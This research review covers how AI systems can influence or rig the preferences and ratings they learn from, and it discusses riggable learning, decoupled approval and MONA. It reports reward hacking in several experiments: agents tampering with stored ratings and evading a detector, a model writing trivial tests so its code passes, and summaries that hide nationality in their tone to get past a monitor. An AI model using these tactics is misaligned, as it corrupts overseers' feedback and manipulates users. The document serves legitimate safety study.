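Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have and what would bring each one about. Choosing an objective is therefore hard even without uncertainty about these facts, which real systems would have to estimate.

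### Influence that people welcome

Some services exist to change what people want. A good teacher makes pupils more interested in the subject, and health campaigns try to make smoking less appealing. Carroll and colleagues note that such influence may be the main reason to build AI tutors and therapy chatbots.

An example with an AI personal trainer illustrates the difficulty. A tired woman is on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and the trainer can either encourage her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates encouragement at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she has more energy and rates encouragement at 100 and being left alone at −100. She now thinks the trainer should encourage her even when she is tired.

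The numbers and the effects of the actions are exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, so any objective calculated from the numbers alone must treat the two cases alike. If the trainer should encourage her under that objective, the recommender should also convert the user. Many people would want only the first, although Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that encouraging her could be paternalistic, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

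One could object that the numbers omit whatever makes the cases different, and that a fuller description would distinguish the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission. They reply that in practice it would be very hard to elicit everything morally relevant and include it in the model. Designers can pick a suitable objective by hand for either example, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and one objective would have to handle all of them.

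Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, try to supply a fuller description. They object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in real situations, and they consider influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable". In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values, and also has beliefs about the facts, which the model tracks separately. The system tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

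- **Inner coherence** limits how much the system sets a person's urges, goals and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement** requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not regret what happened.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the system may shift the person's preferences relative to a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that the system not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape preferences.
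- **Empowerment** requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what the person wants.

A designer can separate the two cases by tracking beliefs. The recommender makes its user's beliefs less accurate, so epistemic integrity rules out the conspiracy content. The trainer can encourage exercise without saying anything false. Reflective endorsement would not separate them, because the user who comes to believe the conspiracy has no regrets either.

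A recommender that polarises its readers with accurate but one-sided posts is harder to rule out. Its readers may approve of the result, and the posts need not make any particular belief less accurate. That leaves bounded influence, which requires

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $E_\pi[\theta_t]$ is the person's expected preferences at step *t* under the system's policy, $E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]$ is the same expectation under a baseline policy, *d* measures the distance between them, and *B* is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step to prevent sudden shifts.

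Kanwal and Tran leave *B*, *d* and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system, and concede that comparing with no intervention would be wrong for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. The formula also has a gap because it compares averages. On a scale from left to right, a moderate reader who is equally likely to end up on the far left or the far right has the same expected position as one who stays moderate. A recommender could polarise that reader without using up any of *B*.

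## Asking about preferences without steering the answer

An assistant often has to ask about a person's preferences before it can judge outcomes by them. If it also earns reward for satisfying whatever preferences it learns, it can earn more by asking questions that elicit preferences that are easy to satisfy. In a forum post, *rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot guards the private areas of an online forum and earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter. It checks for that right by asking for a password, so it can earn more by telling people the password.

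Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a particular answer in this way.

### Choosing which parent to ask

In the main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. The child can ask only one parent and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function scores 10 and one who adopts the doctor's scores 1.

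Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking then teaches it nothing, and it chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask. A child that maximises reward will ask its mother.

Now suppose the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. Each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, that choice still decides its career. The choice can matter unless the parents are sure to agree, for instance because they settled on a career beforehand without telling the child which.

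To state this formally, let *h* be the history of actions and observations so far and $h_n$ a complete history. The agent has a prior ξ, which gives a probability to each possible environment μ. A learning process ρ gives each reward function *R* a probability once the history is complete, and $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The average that the agent should expect to end up with under a policy π is

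$$L(\pi \mid h) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

| Learning process | Condition |
|---|---|
| Riggable | $L(\pi \mid h) \neq L(\pi' \mid h)$ for some history and some pair of policies |
| Unriggable | $L(\pi \mid h) = L(\pi' \mid h)$ for every history and every pair of policies |
| Uninfluenceable | $P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$ for some η, every *R* and every $h_n$ |

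In the last condition, η is a rule that assigns each environment a reward function, or probabilities over several. The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect the evidence to move them in a direction it chooses.

The child who thinks all four combinations equally likely has a learning process that is unriggable, but the child can still influence it. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so η would have to link this world to banking. If it instead asks its father and hears "doctor", η would have to link the same world to medicine, and no rule can do both.

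### Why a fixed average is not enough

An agent can exploit a process that it cannot rig. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a one-half chance that it will be rewarded for a win by white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

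Unriggability is also fragile, as *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains. The only reason the child can't rig its career is that it thinks both parents are equally likely to say "banker". If it learns from its father's diary that he admires doctors, it can make "banker" the more likely answer by asking its mother instead.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if we can change the set of possible environments. The post illustrates this with a ghost that has already chosen the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. Every answer is exactly as likely as before, but both parents' answers now have the same cause, so reading the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations of both equally. Designers get this stability only if something like the ghost exists.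 For a system that learns preferences, that would be a settled preference underlying all of a person's answers.

### Losing reward by every standard

Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now costs 1 point whichever career the child adopts.

| Action | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
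| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father would earn the child one more point under either reward function. But asking the mother makes the child a banker, who scores 9, and asking the father makes it a doctor, who scores 1, so the child asks the mother.

An agent with an unriggable process never does this. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if one can replace its reward functions with others, in a way that preserves averages, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty under all of them. The original reward functions need not produce such a sacrifice. Without the 1-point penalty, for example, the child who asks its mother loses nothing by either standard.

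They also trained agents with Q-learning in a small grid world. Money for the banker (worth 10) and a stethoscope for the doctor (worth 1) lie next to the starting square. The father is nearby, the mother is further away, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The repaired agent in the table always aims for the career its mother would recommend, and the last two columns score both agents by that career.

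| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its actual score | Repaired agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
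| Both the same, either career equally likely | Asks its father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the ordinary agent already knows that its mother will say "banker", it still walks over to hear her say it, because it becomes a banker only by hearing the answer. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them. An assistant that behaved this way might keep asking a question whose answer benefits it and never ask one whose answer could make its job harder. The repaired agent scores better partly because the experimenters took the mother's answer as correct.

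### What the person would have said

The solution is to make the reward depend on what the person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the message.

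For any learning process ρ and default policy $\bar\pi$, the repaired rule is

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\bar\pi}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

For each possible environment, we work out which histories the default policy would produce, then use the reward functions that the original process would have learned from them. If the child's default is to ask its mother, it should pursue the career she would have recommended, even if it speaks only to its father. His answer then matters only as evidence of what she would have said. In the terms of Farquhar and colleagues, this is a policy baseline for the person's stated preferences.

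The repair requires a prior over environments, a rule that links each environment to preferences, and a way to compute what would have happened under the default. Everitt and colleagues describe a more direct method. The agent treats the person's true preferences as a hidden quantity and infers them from what the person says and does. The designers must then specify how likely each answer is given each possible preference. The agent can't learn this from its data because it never observes the preferences. If the designers wrongly give equal credibility to an expert and a fool who approves of everything, for example, the agent may consult both and average their answers.

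The counterfactual method avoids that problem, but it requires the process that produces people's answers to be learnable and to work the same way in the actual and imagined worlds. The agent may also ignore a real change of mind. If a patient reconsiders after talking to a nurse she would not have met under the default policy, the agent will keep acting on her earlier view. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

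Neither method removes the incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about her preferences. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that summarises the rigging paper, raises a different objection. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change which reward function it learns, so the process is unriggable, but it still has an incentive to drug the teacher. The same problem arises for the medical adviser whose reward is patients' reported satisfaction, because protecting the choice of reward function doesn't protect the people whose reactions that function measures.

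### Two wordings of the same question

An agent that can talk to only one person can still bias the answer through the way it words its questions. Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife. True statements can also bias the answer. Suppose the medical adviser asks patients whether they care more about a longer life or more comfort, and then arranges their care to match. Before they answer, it can start with either the extra time that treatment offers or the side effects. In this invented case, it scores 0.6 for a patient who asks for a longer life and 0.9 for one who asks for comfort, which is easier to provide, so it has an incentive to start with the side effects.

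| Wording | Answer "longer life" | Answer "comfort" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time first | 80 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 0.66 |
| Side effects first | 50 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 0.75 |

The expected reward function depends on the wording, so the process is riggable, and the adviser will mention side effects first. If the designers require it to mention extra time first, it can no longer choose the order. The adviser can then learn each patient's answer to this one question without being able to change it, as long as nothing it says earlier in the conversation affects the answer.

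Fixing the wording doesn't help the 30 patients in 100 whose answer depends on it. They now receive care aimed at a longer life because the designers chose one wording, and would have received care aimed at comfort under the other. The definitions give no reason to prefer either wording. Choosing the wording by a coin flip outside the adviser's control would also make the process uninfluenceable, but it would settle those patients' care by chance.

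The designers could instead let the adviser use either wording, but have it act on the answer each patient would have given under the default wording, which mentions extra time first. Suppose a patient hears about side effects first and answers "comfort". If the wording moves people in only one direction, 30 of the 50 patients who give this answer would have said "longer life" under the default, so the adviser should put the probability that she would have done so at 60%. A randomised trial of the two wordings would reveal the 80 and the 50, but not how many patients would change their answer with the wording. If some patients react in the opposite direction, the probability could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Asking each patient both questions would help, though her first answer may affect her second.

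Equal totals wouldn't make the wordings safe either. Suppose 40 patients in 100 answer "comfort" to each wording, but not the same 40. An adviser that knows nothing about a patient can't steer her answer by choosing the wording, but one that has read her messages may be able to tell which wording will get "comfort" from her, just as the child could use the diary.

### Whether there is a preference to discover

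The theory assumes that some rule correctly links facts about the world to what the person wants. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that observable facts alone can't supply this rule, and that a process may learn a real fact but the wrong one. In its example, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and believing him counts as proper learning, although he may be the liar. The AI could instead work out which guard is honest and believe him once it is certain. This sounds better, but the AI can rig the process by stopping just short of certainty.

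People may also have no settled preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to train chatbots. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning, and a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Some of that variation would probably have occurred with identical wording, as the "Hello" ratings suggest. The figure is also only indirect evidence about how a system could steer answers, because the wording varied in the requests being rated, not in the question put to the rater.

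Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion and answer anyway from people who form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Shoppers often seem to form preferences on the spot. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were to imagine buying. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The study counted any answer as a success, so it doesn't show whether different examples would have led to different preferences. The paper's formal model assumes they wouldn't, because each user in the model has a target item in mind from the start and the conversation only makes the user aware of that item's features.

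An assistant that helps people in this way can't simply avoid leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026), which evaluates AI interviewers, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains presuppositions or evaluates the person's previous answer. By that definition, it is leading to explain a fabric to someone who has never heard of it or to tell a patient about a side effect she didn't know of.

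A system can at least record that a preference is missing. One system tested in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) asks users how they like information presented and passes a profile to a separate assistant, with instructions to leave out anything the user has no strong preference about. The medical adviser could do the same for patients who answer its two wordings differently, but it would still have to arrange some kind of care for them.

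## Decoupled approval and short-sighted training

A system can bias a person's answers by how it words a question and by what it does before asking. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user addicted to games, the user becomes easier to predict and please, and the ratings go up. Path-specific objectives and uninfluenceable learning deal with this by estimating what the person would have wanted without the influence. Decoupled approval doesn't need that estimate, because it only changes which action the system asks about.

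*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from approval feedback, which is the judge's opinion of an action as a whole, including its later consequences. An ordinary reward, by contrast, measures what has just happened, such as a click. Because approval already takes later consequences into account, the system can pick whichever action the judge approves of most and ignore all later ratings.

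### Rating one action while taking another

The safest way to collect approval would be for the agent to describe each action and have the judge rate it before the agent acts. An action that tampers with the ratings (changes them without improving the work) could not raise its own rating, because the judge would already have given it. But the judge would have to answer before every step.

Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the judge to rate the other, and only that rating updates the policy. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective whose baseline is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

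In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions, which we can call working and tampering. The judge's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the judge gives. If the agent always asks about the action it has just taken, working gets a rating of 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

Now suppose the agent decouples the two and currently chooses each action half the time. Four combinations are equally likely:

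| Action taken | Action asked about | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

Questions about working get an average rating of 6, and questions about tampering get 5. Both questions get the extra 10 points equally often, so working still rates higher by its true margin of 1. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9.

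Uesato and colleagues build this into two standard learning algorithms. The first is the policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly after each rating:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, *k* is the action asked about in state *s*, and $\tilde d$ is the rating received. The last term is the direction that makes *k* more likely, so a higher rating produces a larger step in that direction.

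This term is 0.5 for working and −0.5 for tampering when the two actions are equally likely and a single number θ controls the odds of working. The average update over the four rows is (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10) / 4 = 0.25. Honest ratings would give the same average. Without decoupling, the average is (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10) / 2 = −2.25, which pushes the agent towards tampering nine times as hard as honest ratings push it towards working.

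The proof generalises this cancellation. Each rating is the true approval plus a corruption *c* caused by the action taken, which adds $E[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$ to the average update. Since the agent drew *k* independently of the action it took, this equals $E[c]$ times $E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$. The second factor is always zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. The cancellation holds only on average. A single rating of 10 for tampering still moves the policy toward tampering, and an 11 for working on another step has to offset it.

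### The correction that Q-learning needs

The second algorithm is Q-learning, which here estimates the judge's approval instead of future reward. Drawing the two actions independently at each step is not enough.

Suppose that in one half of training the agent picks tampering 90% of the time, and in the other half it picks working 90% of the time. These invented figures show the average ratings in each half:

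| Half of training | Rating for working | Rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly tampering | 10 | 9 |
| Mostly working | 2 | 1 |

Working is rated 1 point higher than tampering in both halves. But the agent asks about tampering mainly in the first half, when every rating is inflated, and about working mainly in the second. Over all of training, the ratings for tampering average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, while those for working average 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An agent that averaged its ratings would conclude that tampering was better, even though no action ever influenced the rating it received.

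Uesato and colleagues fix this by making each step inversely proportional to the question's probability, so the questions the agent seldom asks get larger steps. Both halves then count equally, and the averages are 6 and 5. They prove that, with this correction, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the differences in the judge's true approval.

In 98 of 100 runs of the two-action example with random starting estimates, the corrected algorithm favoured working over the other action on more than 80% of steps. Without the correction, that happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling it never did. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in 95 of 100 runs. Another experiment compared policy-gradient agents with and without decoupling in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments. The decoupled agents reached at least 80% of the achievable score in all 1,000, while the others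 did so in only 35% of them.

### Influence that favours one answer

All of these guarantees assume that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. Some assumption is unavoidable, because if tampering replaced every rating with the same number, the ratings would contain no information to learn from.

A good mood may come close to meeting the condition, since a cheerful user might rate everything slightly higher. Persuasion usually doesn't meet it, because if an assistant convinces a user that a supplement works, the user will rate recommendations of that supplement higher, but not much else. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if taking it raises the ratings for that same action, and they consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

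In the two-action example, suppose tampering adds 10 points only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability *q*, ratings of working average 1 and ratings of tampering average 10*q*. Decoupling favours working if *q* is below 0.1. Above that, it favours tampering, which raises *q* further. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee would survive if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. The calculation also assumes that the effect wears off before the next question, whereas a user who stays convinced will keep giving biased ratings whatever the assistant does next.

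### Blocks that store the rating

Most simulations can't show tampering, because the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional simulated world, to remove that protection. It stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The blocks represent a human judge, and moving them corresponds to changing the judge's preferences or answers.

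Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point. A large one, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting it ends the episode. The approval came from a neural network rather than from people. The network had already learned the task from secure rewards, and its approval did not take tampering into account. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored rating was ever off by more than 10.

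| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

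The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate. Decoupled Q-learning did not. Even without the correction for rare questions, though, it tampered in 19% of episodes, less than Q-learning without decoupling.

The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not encountered before. An agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

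Much of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Switching from ordinary rewards to approval, and optimising each step only for that step's approval, cut tampering from 78% to between 18% and 26%. These agents threw a block when they came across one on the way to an apple, but didn't go looking for blocks. In a second task, where the approving network did penalise tampering, every approval agent tampered in 3% of episodes or fewer, and decoupling didn't reduce this further.

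The experiment would be hard to repeat with human judges, because training took roughly 100 million steps and a person asked about an action the agent didn't take has to imagine its consequences. The results average only two runs per agent, although tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs except under ordinary reinforcement learning.

### One step at a time

*MONA*, whose title is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", concentrates on the short-sighted part of this design. It aims to prevent strategies in which an early action sets up a later reward that the designers would not want to give. The agent's score for a step is

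$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the judge's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards of all later steps, and MONA leaves them out. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the judge could see in advance why they would.

No causal path leads from the present action to its score through any later state or rating, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or ratings. It still has one on the judge's rating of the present step. Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender showed its strongly left-wing user right-wing posts early on because they made later clicks more likely, even though each post lost it 0.3 clicks on average. A recommender trained with MONA would get no credit for those later clicks, so it would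 show right-wing posts only if the judge's approval made up for the lost 0.3. A judge who valued a balanced feed might give that much approval, and the posts would then polarise the user as a side effect.

*MONA* tests the method in three environments. In each, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA receive the same feedback and differ only in how far ahead they optimise.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model rewards it for tests that are valid and correct, but not for tests that cover the problem well. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied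 tests and code that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that neither model had seen.

The second environment is closer to the problem of influencing a judge. The model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In the invented data, the correct answer is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while their income and expenses indicate the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

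Ordinary training produced nearly perfect scores. A monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality but found almost nothing, because the summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 described her favourably as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the experimenters changed only her nationality to English, the summary described her as having "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

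The third environment is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

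The approval in the grid was unusually good, since the experimenters calculated it from a policy that already did the task properly. Even so, agents that received it and optimised over many steps learned to block the camera. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, agents cheated only when they looked further ahead. By analogy, a moderately short horizon might remove the reward for influence that takes months to produce a benefit, but even the shortest horizon would leave the reward for influence that produces one within a single reply.

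### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained this way gives up good strategies that the judge can't recognise in advance. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which top players took for a blunder until the game was over. A judge who rated moves one at a time would have given it a low rating. The loan model's drop from a nearly perfect score to 0.4 is the same kind of loss, although in that case the designers wanted it.

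How much an agent loses depends on the judge. *MONA* proves that an agent will find the best possible policy if the approval for each action equals the true value of everything that could follow from it. If the approval is instead based on how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as that expert. The paper does not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, arguing that developers could still detect and correct most cheating. It proposes the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

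Approval that designers have to learn from data may reduce performance more. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath ran most settings only once, for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of camera-blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

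Short-sighted training also offers no guarantee. An action that the judge likes for good reasons may happen to be the first step of a harmful strategy, and a later step can then exploit it. The method covers only the training it is applied to. If developers then select among trained systems by their long-term results, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, they bring back the longer horizon.

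### Approval that depends on results

The judge must rate an action by forecasting its consequences, before seeing what they are. Rating it afterward would give the agent credit for consequences it was supposed to ignore, even if the rating would seem more accurate.

*MONA* tried a version of this with the loan applications. The experimenters gave each summary to a separate copy of the language model, which decided on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval instead of the monitor's rating. The copy never changed, so the summarising model couldn't train it or coordinate with it. But the summarising model still learned to sway the copy's decisions by making its summaries sound more positive or more negative depending on the applicant's nationality.

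The summariser was as short-sighted as before and could not change its reader permanently. It needed only a reader that responded to tone and a score that depended on the reader's decision. The same is true of the medical adviser if its approval depends on what patients go on to choose.

### Reading a message in order to rate it

Decoupling relies on the judge being able to rate an action without undergoing it. A judge can read "throw the block" and give it a low rating without the block being thrown. But when the action is a message, the judge has to read the message to rate it, and reading it is what changes the judge. Even asking before acting fails here, because a persuasive message has already influenced the judge by the time the judge rates it.

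We can write the rating of a candidate message *k* as

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'} + b(k)$$

where δ is the approval the judge would give without being swayed, $c_{s'}$ is the effect of whatever the system actually did, and *b*(*k*) is the amount by which reading *k* raises its own rating. Independent sampling cancels the second term. It can't cancel the third, which arrives with the question, so the system learns to send the message with the highest δ + *b*.

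Suppose the medical adviser asks patients to rate its wordings out of 10, and a patient who wasn't swayed would give both wordings a 7. Reading the survival rates reassures the actual patient, so she gives that wording an 8. Anything the adviser told her earlier may raise or lower both ratings equally, but the survival wording still rates one point higher. It keeps this advantage even if the adviser rarely sends it, because a persuasive message has its effect every time someone rates it. A self-aggrandizing action, by contrast, has to be common before the agent benefits, because it raises its own rating only when the agent has just taken it.

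Short-sightedness doesn't help either, because the patient reads and rates the message within the same step. *MONA* says that it can't prevent a chatbot from choosing replies that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. The size of a step also matters, because if designers treat a whole conversation as one step, everything the system does to the user between the first message and the last counts towards a single rating. *MONA* advises making steps small enough that none can do unacceptable harm, but even a single persuasive reply may be too large a step.

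The judge could instead rate a general rule, such as "give the survival rates first". Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to collect approval for such high-level actions anyway, because people find them easier to rate than small ones. A patient can think about the rule without seeing the figures in that order. But the rule doesn't specify the exact sentences, and the problem returns if the system also learns from ratings of those.

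### A judge who is not the patient

Designers can also get ratings from someone other than the person receiving the advice. If a doctor rates the adviser's messages and never learns what patients chose, a patient's decision can't affect the adviser's score, so the adviser has no instrumental control incentive on that decision. A doctor can also check the figures and has less at stake than someone facing an operation.

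The agent now has an incentive to persuade the doctor. *MONA* acknowledges that an agent trained this way still gains by making its judge think an action will turn out well. Messages that persuade a doctor may well work on patients too, since in McNeil and colleagues' experiment the survival wording swayed physicians as much as it swayed patients. Adding more doctors would average out their individual quirks but not a bias they share.

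A reader raised this problem in the comments on the blog post that accompanies *MONA*, objecting that training would produce actions that look good to the judges without being useful. Someone proposed in reply that AI systems argue for and against each step in front of a human judge, and added that it is surely easier to fool a person about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. That is a reasonable argument for judging steps rather than results, but judging steps offers little protection when the step is a persuasive message.

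Designers could instead get the forecast from a better predictor, such as a prediction market, where traders bet on how each action will turn out. *MONA* warns that this can fail even if the predictor is right. In the loan example, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary's tone and correctly predict a high reward. The judge would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

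A doctor who can't be fooled may still reward the adviser for steering patients. The doctor considers an action's later consequences when deciding whether to approve it, and the survival wording leads more patients to choose surgery. If the doctor knows how patients respond to each wording and cares only about how satisfied they will be, the doctor's forecast for each wording will equal the score the adviser earned when patients rated the adviser. The adviser will therefore use the survival wording every time, as before.

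## How influence persists after the incentive is removed

The adviser rated by a doctor kept its incentive because the doctor's forecasts depended on what patients would choose. But a system can keep changing people even after a design has completely removed the incentive. It may respond to something else that changes along with their opinions, or it may change their opinions as a by-product of the work that earns it reward.

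### A proxy for the person's opinions

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender by the clicks it would get if users still had their original opinions. They also warned that removing an incentive means little in practice if other variables act as "proxies" for the protected one. The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed this warning into an objection, using the example of a mobile game.

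A system picks the first opponent for each new player and earns reward when the player buys equipment afterward. Players can buy a longsword for 5 coins or a showy mace for 20 (the prices are invented). New players know that the weapons are equally good. A player who loses to a strong opponent who uses a longsword still considers the weapons equal and buys the cheaper longsword. A player who loses to a strong opponent who uses a mace concludes that they lost because of the mace, and buys one. The system therefore learns to pick opponents who use maces.

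To stop this, the designers score the system by what each player would spend if they still ranked the weapons as they did at the start. If the ranking were all that the opponent's weapon changed, this would work. A player who thought the weapons equal would buy the longsword after either fight, so both opponents would score 5 and the system would gain nothing by misleading players. (It would have no reason to avoid misleading them either, since the two opponents tie.)

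But players also learn to use a weapon by watching an opponent use it, so the mace changes their skills as well as their ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Weapon the player can use | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Weapons equal | Longsword | 5 |
| Mace | Mace better | Mace | 20 |
| Mace, with the original ranking put back | Weapons equal | Mace | ? |

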